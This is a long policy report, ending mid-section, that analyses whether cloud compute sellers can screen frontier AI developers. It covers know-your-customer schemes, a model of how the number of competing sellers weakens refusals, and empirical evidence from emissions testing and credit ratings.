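# Competition among compute sellers and whether cloud providers can act as safety gatekeepers for frontier AI

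## Compute sellers and the proposal to make them check their customers

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many of the companies that build the most capable models rent a large part of the compute they need. A compute seller is any company that rents out compute, usually called a "compute provider" or "cloud provider" in the policy literature. Since 2023, a number of researchers and at least one large cloud company have argued that compute sellers should check who their customers are and what the compute is for, and should in some cases withhold it. That would make compute sellers gatekeepers, meaning private parties that can prevent a wrong by withholding something the wrongdoer needs.

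### What sellers rent out, and who they are

Training a model means running a large body of data through it and adjusting its internal values, the weights, until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which researchers count to measure the size of a training run. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, estimate that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling roughly every six months. They also explain why policy writers settled on compute rather than data or algorithms. A large cluster of chips draws a lot of power and is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep someone from using them. Their use is easy to measure, and few companies design, make or house them.

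A frontier training customer is a developer that rents compute to train a model at or near the highest current capability. It needs many chips, and it needs them close together. The chips work on one job and constantly exchange intermediate results, so a slow connection or a slow chip delays the rest. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that the technology of the time required the chips to be in the same place.

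Recent reporting on SpaceX illustrates how hard it is to host a frontier training run. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in early 2026 and planned to train its most advanced models on three data-centre sites joined into one cluster. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of what unnamed insiders told Bloomberg, the first site, Colossus 1 in Memphis, was more than 10 miles from the other two, and ageing network equipment made the delays worse. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of Nvidia chips, and a joined cluster runs closer to the speed of its slowest hardware than of its fastest. SpaceX rented the site to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026), which cites the same Bloomberg report. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's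 inefficient mixed-architecture design* puts the site at over 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts, and adds that Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly to serve existing users. Serving users (inference) makes lighter demands on the links between sites than training does, so more companies can sell some kind of compute than can host a frontier training run.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest sellers, known as hyperscalers. Heim and colleagues also count Oracle, Meta and several Chinese companies as hyperscalers. Oracle runs a general cloud and rents out AI clusters from it. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Some AI developers, including SpaceX, also rent out capacity they built for themselves, which hardly any did when the main policy papers appeared. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns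 billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money this way, from two companies whose models compete with its own.

Some frontier developers also own a great deal of compute. Google rents from SpaceX and builds AI data centres for its own products. A check at the point of sale misses the compute a developer runs in-house unless the rules treat internal use as a sale, as Heim and colleagues recommend.

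### Refusing, setting conditions, monitoring and cutting off

A seller that wants or is required to influence what a customer does can act at several points. It can refuse the order, or it can require the customer to meet a condition, such as a safety test or an outside audit, to get or keep the compute. During the contract, it can monitor how the customer uses the chips and report what it sees to a government. It can also cut the customer off. Cutting a customer off means losing revenue the seller was counting on, rather than only potential revenue as with a refusal, and it may put the seller in breach of contract.

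Any of these can happen by the seller's own choice or because the law requires it. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What the seller does | By its own choice | Under a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Turns down a developer whose safety practices it distrusts | Turns down a company on a government restricted list |
| Set a condition | Writes an outside audit into the contract | Withholds the chips until the customer proves that it notified the government of the run |
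| Monitor and report | Compares use with the stated purpose under its own terms | Sends the regulator a file on a customer that fits a high-risk profile |
| Cut off | Ends service for breach of its acceptable use policy | Stops supply on a regulator's order |

An acceptable use policy is the set of standard terms listing what a cloud customer may not do and how the seller may respond. Heim and colleagues write that sellers could help governments enforce rules and could also extend their own terms of service to cover the safe development of AI, enforcing those terms themselves. In their passage on self-regulation, they do not discuss what a seller might lose by setting stricter terms than its rivals.

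The effect of competition differs greatly between the columns. If the law requires one seller to refuse a customer, other sellers should have to refuse it too, at least in the same country, whereas a customer refused on a seller's own judgement can try another seller.

The reason for a refusal also matters. Sellers turn customers away or end contracts because they doubt the customer can pay, because they have no free chips or because they want the chips back. Musk has said that SpaceX may end its agreement with Anthropic early, given enough notice, if compute becomes very scarce, 凤凰网科技 reports. Ending it for that reason would not show whether SpaceX is willing to cut off a customer over safety. The reasons are harder to tell apart when the seller also builds models, since it can describe a refusal that hurts a rival as a safety precaution.

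### The know-your-customer scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for a legal duty to check customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they require a bank to identify its client and the client's real owners, monitor the account and report suspicious activity. When the paper was written, no US law required cloud companies to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI compute. US export controls stopped certain chips from reaching China but left Chinese users free to rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim wanted a scheme that would close that gap and also give the government a view of risky development at home. A US export rule of November 2026 addresses the gap for users tied to China and some other countries (Jones Day, *United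 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

The scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so a customer at this level could handle the paperwork, and in 2023 the rule would have covered only a handful of models. They expected that number to grow, since training compute was doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, the largest training runs would use 8 to 64 times as much compute after three years. More efficient algorithms have the opposite effect, because a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. For both reasons, the government would have to review the threshold regularly with industry.

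Sellers can count operations without seeing any code or data, because they already bill by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour. The conversion is a multiplication:

operations = chips × hours × peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer using about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 34% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. That was the threshold in Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 AI order, which is no longer in force. The customer would use 129.6 million chip-hours, with about 7.7 × 10^17 operations in each. A seller that assumed 50% utilisation would estimate about 47% more operations for the same customer.

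A second source of error is that the count covers everything a customer runs, including the many designs developers try before and during the main training run. Egan and Heim note that the total may be two to four times the compute of the final training run. The count is therefore an upper limit on the compute used for any single model, and some customers will cross the threshold without having trained a model of that size.

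For a customer above the threshold, the seller would collect the company's ordinary legal details: its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, senior managers and board. It would also identify key staff and every beneficial owner, recording each person's date of birth, nationality, home address and an official identity number. US rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who controls the company in practice or holds at least 25% of it. The seller would check the details it collected against government registries. It would also ask for a general description of what the compute is for and, if the customer plans to rent it to someone else, who that is.

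The seller would then compare the customer with a government-defined high-risk profile. Possible signs include being on a sanctions or export-control list, strong links to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or an order for far more compute than current leading models use. The seller would report matches to a new AI regulation unit that Egan and Heim propose within the US Department of Commerce. The unit could order a seller to pause or stop service and fine sellers that ignore the rules. Egan and Heim insist on real penalties because US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties in its first years, and most banks did not comply until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

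The scheme itself would forbid rather little. Egan and Heim would bar companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties under export restrictions, from renting compute above the threshold without a licence. A government could then add other rules to KYC, such as requiring developers to prove that they follow safe-development practices before they get access. Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI that year, which Egan and Heim count as goodwill that a regulator could use. Microsoft's position is also consistent with commercial interest, since a legal duty would apply to its rivals too.

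### Four roles for a seller

Heim and colleagues expanded the proposal the following year, giving sellers four roles. As a *securer*, a seller protects the customer's model from theft, for instance by limiting which staff can access the servers that hold its weights. Heim and colleagues judge present measures good enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. The role of *record keeper* requires little beyond what sellers already do. The seller stores its billing data on chips and hours so that investigators can trace a harmful model back to the company that trained it.

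The *verifier* has a more active job, which is to check customers' declarations against what the hardware shows. A customer might declare, for example, that it is training several small models, each below the reporting threshold. A large training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with a recognisable pattern of communication between machines and little outside internet traffic, whereas a service that answers users' questions has constant outside traffic. Classifiers have distinguished types of AI job with 95% accuracy on a research data set, but the researchers ran most of those jobs themselves under tidy conditions. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers may also disguise their work, though this makes it less efficient. *Governing Through the Cloud* left that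 problem open, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still found no systematic test of such classifiers against deliberate disguise.

As an *enforcer*, the seller acts on a violation. In Heim and colleagues' simplest example, the seller withholds compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Lighter measures include slowing a suspicious job while someone investigates it. Sellers already have the controls to shut an account and use them routinely.

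Compute sellers can check only some facts about their customers. A seller knows who the customer is, how much compute the customer uses and roughly what type of work it is. It cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test without looking at the customer's code and data, which sellers promise not to do. Confidential computing, in which the chip certifies a fact about a job and reveals nothing else, might let sellers verify these things without that access, but in 2024 nobody had validated it for this use in commercial operation. Until somebody does, a seller that makes a safety test a condition of service has to rely on the developer's documents or an outside auditor.

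### One order, from contract to report

An imaginary company, Larkfield, wants 60,000 H100 chips for 40 days and says it will use them to run a chatbot. The order comes to 57.6 million chip-hours, about 44% of the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the full checks do not yet apply. A careful seller would probably begin them anyway, because an order this large goes through a sales team rather than a web form, and the seller wants to know that it will be paid.

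Larkfield extends the contract. Its compute use passes 50% of the threshold on day 45 and 80% on day 72, the two points at which Egan and Heim suggest a warning. The seller now asks for the full file. One document shows that a holding company owns 30% of Larkfield, so the seller has to find the person behind that company. It learns the person's name but can't establish where the money came from. Unclear funding is one of the signs in the high-risk profile, so the seller sends a report to the Department of Commerce, and Larkfield has to explain the source or risk losing access. If the checks are still incomplete on day 90, when Larkfield reaches the threshold, the seller must end the service.

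Meanwhile, the seller's engineers see 60,000 chips under a steady load with almost no outside traffic, which does not look like the use of a chatbot. Under the wider scheme of Heim and colleagues, the seller asks Larkfield about this, and Larkfield replies that it is training several small models. But the communication between the machines suggests one large job, so the seller refers the case to the regulator, which can order a pause.

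Nobody in this example has learned whether Larkfield's model is dangerous. If the company had named its owners, explained where its money came from and described the run truthfully, it could have gone ahead under the KYC scheme alone. Refusing a customer on safety grounds also requires either a law that sets safety conditions for developers or a seller that decides for itself.

### Few sellers, or every seller

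Each seller can check identities, count chip-hours and file reports on its own, so these measures don't depend on how many sellers there are, provided the law covers all of them. A larger market gives the regulator more companies to inspect but doesn't change what each seller has to do.

Other parts of the scheme do depend on a small market. Egan and Heim expect the burden to be light because the rule would apply to few customers at few US sellers. They name Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as companies with the means to comply and with public commitments to responsible AI. A young seller with a small staff fits that description less well, and compliance can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on it in 2022.

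The defence against splitting also depends on there being few sellers. Bank customers who wanted to avoid reports on transactions above $10,000 broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could likewise spread a training run over several sellers and stay below the threshold at each. If the run needs R operations and the threshold is T, the developer needs more than R/T sellers. Heim and colleagues assume a threshold just above the current models and a next generation that takes ten times as much compute. The developer would then need more than ten sellers, and they doubt that it could find so many with enough capacity, let alone without being noticed. The argument is sound for a run of that size but much weaker for a smaller one, since a run at twice the threshold needs only three sellers. Training across distant sites is physically difficult, which makes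 splitting harder in either case, though less so when the developer trains at one seller after another and moves the partly trained model between them. For that case, Heim and colleagues want sellers to record the rate of use as well as the total, because a customer may compute fast enough for a reportable run without reaching the threshold at any one seller.

Sellers could more reliably catch a training run split among several of them if they compared customer records. US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. Egan and Heim ask the antitrust authorities for guidance, noting that these authorities have previously accepted the sharing of information on cybersecurity threats.

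In both papers, the concern about customers going elsewhere is mainly that they will go to other countries. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, customers who value their privacy might leave for places with lighter rules, which could over time weaken the US position in compute. Heim and colleagues share this worry and add that sellers might move too. Their main remedy is international agreement, possibly with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide regime in which every large seller must deny compute above the threshold to users it has not verified.

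The move from one seller to another in the same country gets less attention. Heim and colleagues say only that a seller that denies access can stop a customer from building a system "with that provider", and they call for research on how readily businesses would relocate to avoid oversight. They expect their measures to have a limited effect on competition and leave the full analysis to others, but they also warn that heavy requirements could keep small firms out and strengthen the hyperscalers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states more directly that a customer that cannot get compute from one seller can divide its needs among several others, or among several countries, and that each seller's records cover only its own machines.

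Some objections to the proposal have little to do with the number of sellers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a complaint that KYC for cloud companies conflicts with privacy law, and doubts that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the literature finds that intermediaries such as cloud companies are necessary but insufficient, partly because anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. This weakens control over the use of models more than control over the training of new frontier models.

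As of late 2026, no general US duty to check customers covers the training of dangerous models by domestic developers, so each seller largely decides for itself whether to refuse a frontier training customer on safety grounds or attach conditions. The seller has to weigh a very large contract against a risk it can judge only from outside, knowing that the customer may take the same order to a competitor. The papers that designed the gatekeeping role assumed a concentrated market and focused mostly on whether sellers are able to do the job. They paid much less attention to whether sellers would want to, which may depend on how many sellers there are.

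## How the number of sellers could change the decision to refuse

Legal scholars studied gatekeepers decades before the proposals for compute sellers to act as them. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should make gatekeepers liable for misconduct they could have disrupted. Gilson (1990), in *The Devolution of the Legal Profession*, set out the conditions for gatekeeping to work. The gatekeeper must control a service that the wrongdoer cannot do without and be able to detect misuse with some precision. The market must also support the arrangement, meaning that gatekeepers are willing to play the part and customers are willing to accept it. His example is the securities lawyer whose legal opinion a company typically needs before it can sell securities without registering them.

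The number of compute sellers has little effect on how well each one detects misuse, but it affects the other conditions. The model below illustrates how, for a customer whose training run at least some sellers consider too dangerous to host. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented.

### A customer needs only one seller

Suppose that n sellers have both the hardware and the free capacity for the run. The customer fails to get compute only if all n refuse. If each refuses independently with probability r, the chance of that is

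r^n

At r = 0.8, the chance that every seller refuses is 80% with one seller, 51% with three, 33% with five and 11% with ten. It falls because the customer has more sellers to try, even though each is as careful as the single seller was.

Adding gatekeepers would make refusal more effective if the customer needed consent from all of them. Lawyers, investment bankers and accountants often work on the same securities deal, and *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, describes them as an interlocking web of protection. If a fraudulent deal needed the consent of three such firms, and each independently refused 80% of the time, the deal would go through in fewer than 1% of cases. With three rival compute sellers and the same refusal rate, the dangerous run goes ahead in 49% of cases, because the customer needs only one of them to agree.

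Independence is a strong assumption because sellers read the same news and may see the same documents. Suppose that in 70% of cases the evidence is so clear that every seller refuses, and that in the remaining cases each seller refuses one time in three. Each seller still refuses 80% of the time, but the chance that all ten refuse is about 70%, compared with 11% if they decided independently. The number of sellers therefore matters most when careful people disagree about a customer, as they probably do about many frontier developers.

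Customers also look for one favourable answer in the market for credit ratings. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a company that issues an investment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency receives a signal about the investment, which is correct with a known probability between one half and one, and proposes a rating. The company pays only if it chooses to have the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while the rest understand that the agency earns its fee from the company.

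With two honest agencies, the issuer can publish a good rating and withhold a bad one. If each agency's signal is correct 80% of the time, a bad investment gets a good report from a single agency in 20% of cases, and from at least one of two agencies in 36% (1 − 0.8^2, the same calculation as for the compute sellers). Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies produce less total value for issuers, investors and agencies than one does, even though two reports contain more information. This result requires enough trusting investors to make shopping for ratings worthwhile.

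In this model, competition does not make agencies more willing to inflate ratings. An agency with a bad signal inflates the rating if the fee is larger than the future profit it expects to lose by getting caught. A monopolist can charge more for an inflated rating because a first good report is worth more to the issuer than a second, but the monopolist probably also has more future business to lose. When Bolton and colleagues calculate the value of reputation over two periods, agencies inflate under the same condition with or without competition. They also find that two honest agencies are better than one dishonest one. Competition does harm by letting issuers choose among ratings, which can happen even if no agency lowers its standards.

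Reputation probably disciplines compute sellers less than it disciplines rating agencies. A rating is worth paying for only while investors believe it, whereas a chip trains a model equally well whatever people think of its owner. Gilson distinguishes between "market" gatekeepers, whose position and incentives come from what buyers demand, and "public" gatekeepers, whose role comes from legislation. A lawyer who writes a legal opinion can be a market gatekeeper, because the people buying the securities may insist on having one. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm usually buy nothing from the company that rented out the chips, so they can't respond to a careless seller by taking their business elsewhere.

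### Whether refusing is worth the lost business

So far r has been fixed. The second part of the model asks why a seller would refuse at all, and uses four quantities:

- b is the value the seller places on stopping the run.
- q is the chance that all the other capable sellers refuse.
- d is what the seller gains from refusing whatever the others do, such as avoided liability, a better reputation or a clear conscience.
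- m is the profit it loses by refusing.

A seller that serves the customer earns m, and the run goes ahead, which the seller counts as a loss of b. A seller that refuses gains d, but the run still goes ahead with probability 1 − q. It is therefore better to refuse if

d − b(1 − q) > m − b

which simplifies to

bq + d > m

The seller multiplies b by q, the chance that its own refusal stops the buyer from getting compute. A single seller has q = 1 because the buyer has nobody else to ask. With rivals, suppose b = 10, m = 3 and d = 0, and the seller expects each of the n − 1 others to refuse with probability 0.8, so that q = 0.8^(n−1).

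| Capable sellers (n) | Chance all others refuse (q) | Expected value of refusing (bq) | Profit lost (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 3 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 3 | Refuse |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 3 | Refuse |
| 7 | 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | Serve |
| 10 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 3 | Serve |

The seller refuses to host the run when there are six sellers in the market but agrees when there are seven. It thinks the run is equally dangerous in both cases, but with seven sellers it no longer expects its refusal to achieve enough to justify the cost. The switching point is specific to this example, but more generally, a seller can be sincerely worried about a run and still host it because it believes another seller would.

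### The least concerned seller

The other sellers face the same choice, so q depends on what each seller expects the rest to do. Suppose that d = 0 and that every seller values stopping the run more than the lost profit (b > m). If they all expect each other to refuse, then q = 1 and each does best by refusing. This outcome is stable whether there are two sellers or fifty. If they all expect each other to serve, then q = 0 and refusing achieves nothing, so serving is also stable. Universal refusal is therefore possible in a larger market, but the trust it requires is harder to sustain. With b = 10 and m = 3, a seller with one rival refuses if it thinks the rival is more than 30% likely to refuse. With four rivals, it must think each is at least about 74% likely to refuse, and with nine rivals about 87%.

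A single indifferent seller breaks universal refusal, because it has b = 0 and takes the order for any profit. Once the other sellers know about it, they know that q = 0 and that refusing would lose them m without stopping the customer. They will then refuse only if d alone is greater than m. Whether a customer can get compute therefore depends on the least concerned capable seller, and the market's average level of concern is a poor guide to it. Adding a seller that cares as much as the others leaves universal refusal possible, but more sellers make it more likely that at least one is indifferent. If each has a 10% chance of being indifferent, a market of three has no indifferent seller in 73% of cases, and a market of ten has none in only 35%.

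Whether sellers can see each other's refusals also matters. Suppose the customer approaches them in turn, every refusal is public, and every seller is known to have b > m. The last seller knows that the others have refused, so its own answer decides whether the customer is served, and it refuses. The seller before it can predict this and refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier seller. Public refusals therefore prevent the outcome in which every seller serves the customer because it expects another to do so. An indifferent seller will still serve the customer, however many others have publicly refused. Gilson considers a related remedy in accounting, which is to require more disclosure from companies that shop among accountants for a favourable opinion.

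### Shortage, large customers and penalties

The profit lost by refusing, m, is smaller than the profit on the contract if the seller can rent the same chips to someone else. Suppose the contract would earn 3 and the next customer in the queue would bring in 2.5. Then m is only 0.5, and the seller in the table refuses with as many as 14 sellers in the market instead of six. A shortage also reduces n, since a seller with no free chips cannot take the customer its rival turned away. When capacity is plentiful, m and n both rise. Turning away a worrying developer while other customers are waiting is therefore weaker evidence of a seller's willingness to refuse than turning one away and leaving the chips idle. Refusal can still be expensive during a shortage if the dangerous customer offers far more than anyone else in the queue, because m is the difference in profit between that customer and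 the next.

A customer that provides most of a seller's revenue has the opposite effect. By refusing, the seller may lose later orders as well as this one, and it may have borrowed money to build data centres that nobody else will fill at the same price. With m = 9 and the other numbers unchanged, the seller refuses only if it has no rivals, and with m above 10 it would serve the customer even as a monopolist. A market with few sellers can therefore still have weak gatekeepers if each seller depends on one or two developers. Bolton and colleagues reach a similar result for credit ratings, where an agency is more prone to inflate the rating of an issuer that matters more to it, either because the issuer returns often or because its issues are larger.

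A legal penalty for serving the customer affects the decision through d. Its expected size is the penalty multiplied by the chance that a seller which breaks the rule has to pay it. An expected penalty of 1 raises the number of sellers at which the seller in the table still refuses from six to eight. Once the expected penalty is above 3, the seller refuses whatever its rivals do, and neither n nor b affects the decision. The law can therefore bind even a seller that doesn't care about the danger. To stop the customer, the law has to cover every capable seller, and the expected penalty has to be large enough for the contract at stake. An expected penalty of 4 would not deter a seller that stood to lose 9 by refusing.

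Large penalties also have drawbacks. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani, 2003) describes a trade-off between the incentives liability creates and the harm it may do to the markets in which gatekeepers work. Gilson, summarising Kraakman, lists three kinds of cost: running the enforcement system, the precautions gatekeepers take against mistakes, and the burden on honest customers. If a compute seller faces a large fine for serving a dangerous developer but none for turning away a harmless one, it has reason to refuse both. This is one argument for a narrow duty with clear criteria, even though a broad, vague duty might produce more refusals.

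The penalty also loses force if the seller has an easier way to avoid it than refusing the customer. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines a proposal under which gatekeepers would report suspicions about their clients to one designated regulator. In return, those who continued to act in good faith would be immune from liability arising from the information they provided. The article argues that the plan's effectiveness depends on how this immunity interacts with existing liability rules. For a compute seller, such immunity could make reporting a substitute for refusing. The seller would file its report, keep the customer and no longer fear the fine, leaving the regulator to act as the gatekeeper. This could still be an improvement, because a regulator can order every seller to stop.

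### Being less careful instead of saying yes

Sellers can also respond to competition by checking less thoroughly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar choice among teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

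In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only if this team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en)

as long as the result is below 1. Within that range, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. The fraction 1/n has much the same role as q in the model of compute sellers, since in a larger field one participant's caution is less likely to decide the outcome.

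The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two and five teams with e = 0.5. A team gains a lot by taking risks when μ is low, but skill matters more as μ rises.

| What each team knows | Disaster, μ = 1: two teams | Disaster, μ = 1: five teams | Disaster, μ = 5: two teams | Disaster, μ = 5: five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
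| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When everyone's capability is public, how safely the leader acts depends on its lead over the second team, and that lead tends to shrink as more teams enter. So knowing rivals' capability can increase the danger, but public refusals help concerned compute sellers trust one another.

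Two assumptions limit how well the race model applies to compute sellers. In the model, the winner takes everything, while a seller that relaxes its checks gains one customer and leaves its rivals free to serve others. Every team also counts a disaster as the worst outcome, so no team is equivalent to the indifferent seller. More compute sellers could still affect the race indirectly if they let more developers train frontier models, which would increase the number of teams.

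### Conditions and the cost of switching

A seller can set a condition without losing the customer if meeting the condition costs the customer less than moving to a seller that doesn't require it. The cost of moving includes delay, transferring data and adapting software. If an outside audit costs a developer $5 million and moving would cost it $30 million, the seller can demand the audit and keep the contract. The number of rivals matters only if one of them makes moving cheaper.

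More sellers tend to lower k, because the customer can pick the one whose hardware, location and prices suit it best. A developer that already uses several clouds has paid part of the switching cost. A seller acting alone can't set conditions that cost the customer more than k, or the customer will move. If all capable sellers set the same condition, the customer gains nothing by moving and will accept any cost up to the value of the run. Bolton and colleagues find a parallel in their model of the ratings market, where making issuers pay the agency up front, whatever the rating, removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings but still lets issuers shop for them. Requiring every issuer to buy a rating from both agencies removes both problems in the model.

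Customers might even agree to such a rule in advance and then try to escape it. Gilson makes this argument about lawyers who refuse to bring lawsuits meant only to impose costs on the other side. Clients would all ban such suits, he argues, if they had to choose the rules before they knew whether they would be suing or defending. Once a client can gain from one, it has a reason to look for a lawyer who will file it. Gilson concludes that clients who no longer accept the arrangement threaten it, and that the profession alone may be able to do little about that. He calls his account a stylised history and offers no reliable data that lawyers ever did the job well. Similarly, each AI developer could prefer a market in which sellers audit everyone but want an exception for its own run.

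The comparison of c with k also depends on whether the customer expects to meet the condition. For a developer that would pass a safety audit, c is the price of the audit and perhaps a few weeks' delay. For a developer that expects to fail, c includes the loss of the whole run, so it will pay far more to switch sellers. A single seller can therefore most easily impose a condition on the developers it would approve anyway.

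## What happened when gatekeepers competed in other industries

No study has measured how competition affects how strict compute sellers are. Economists have measured its effect on vehicle inspectors and credit rating agencies, and have tested a different way of hiring environmental auditors. Companies that make DNA to order are more like compute sellers, because they screen orders largely by choice, but the evidence on them is weaker. How well each case applies to compute depends on the number of customers, how easily they can switch, who pays the gatekeeper, and how visible a lapse is.

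### Emissions tests in New York

New York licenses private garages to test whether cars meet emissions rules. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could compete by passing cars that should fail but not by charging less. Owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a station that had failed their car. When an owner left, the station also lost their repair work, which can be worth far more than the test.

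Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They compared pass rates, controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the area. Each extra rival raised the chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars pass, that increase equals slightly more than one in every 100 failures. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth. Over the four years, competition accounted for an estimated 39,000 passes.

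Pass rates could be higher near other stations for reasons unrelated to competition, so the researchers looked at cases in which competition should not matter. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, and nearby rivals made no clear difference to those cars' pass rates either.

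The effect was also concentrated in cars from model years 1996 to 2000, which are easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets the car's self-checks, which take time on the road to complete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on these older cars and only one on newer cars. Extra rivals had almost no effect under the slightly stricter test for newer cars, which suggests that the precision of a compute seller's checks could matter as much as the number of its rivals.

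New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was about one percentage point lower, but each additional rival raised it four times as much. On these estimates, new stations become more lenient than established ones once both have five rivals. Four in ten new stations closed within a year, so many were probably desperate for customers. A young neocloud with expensive data centres to fill may be in a similar position.

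Bennett and colleagues inferred leniency from pass rates rather than observing it directly. They caution that the results do not definitively establish cause, because the number of competitors in an area is not random. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that accounts for the results on fleet stations, luxury cars and older cars together.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. A third agency, Fitch, issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, though it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to examine how Moody's and S&P responded to Fitch's growth between 1995 and 2006.

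Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings where Fitch gained market share. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five. The estimate falls to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compare each company with itself over time and allow for changes in its finances. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. Ratings also became less closely related to the yields investors demanded on the bonds.

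The ratings also became worse at predicting default as Fitch's share grew. In one estimate, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a safer investment-grade rating when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Becker and Milbourn conclude that the agencies probably relaxed their standards because competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring. Shopping for ratings, the problem in Bolton and colleagues' model, probably does not explain the decline. Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company could add a Fitch rating but could not suppress a bad one from the other two. If Becker and Milbourn are right, extra compute sellers could make each existing seller less strict, as well as giving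 refused customers somewhere else to go.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the result. They also measure competition by Fitch's market share, but find no relation between it and ratings once they control for unobserved industry effects. Something about an industry might both attract Fitch and raise the industry's ratings, without Fitch's arrival being the cause. The two papers disagree, in effect, about whether Becker and Milbourn had done enough to rule this out. Becker and Milbourn removed constant differences between industries, checked that Fitch's growth did not follow profits or borrowing, and ran a further test using only the growth that Fitch's 1995 share would have predicted.

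The effect on rating levels is therefore unsettled. The finding that ratings became worse at predicting default is separate, but it relies on the same differences in Fitch's growth, so a hidden industry effect could distort it too. The emissions study is better evidence that competition makes gatekeepers lenient, because it includes stations and customers that competition should not affect.

Competition has sometimes improved quality in neighbouring markets. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which the entry of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative. They also cite evidence that competition has positive effects among equity analysts. Investors who use these analysts' work pay for it indirectly, and the analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Regulation can also change how competition affects quality. *Does competition improve sovereign credit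 rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings, finds that the smaller agency DBRS appears to have used relatively lenient ratings to gain on its rivals, but that greater regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings.

### Auditors whom the customer does not choose

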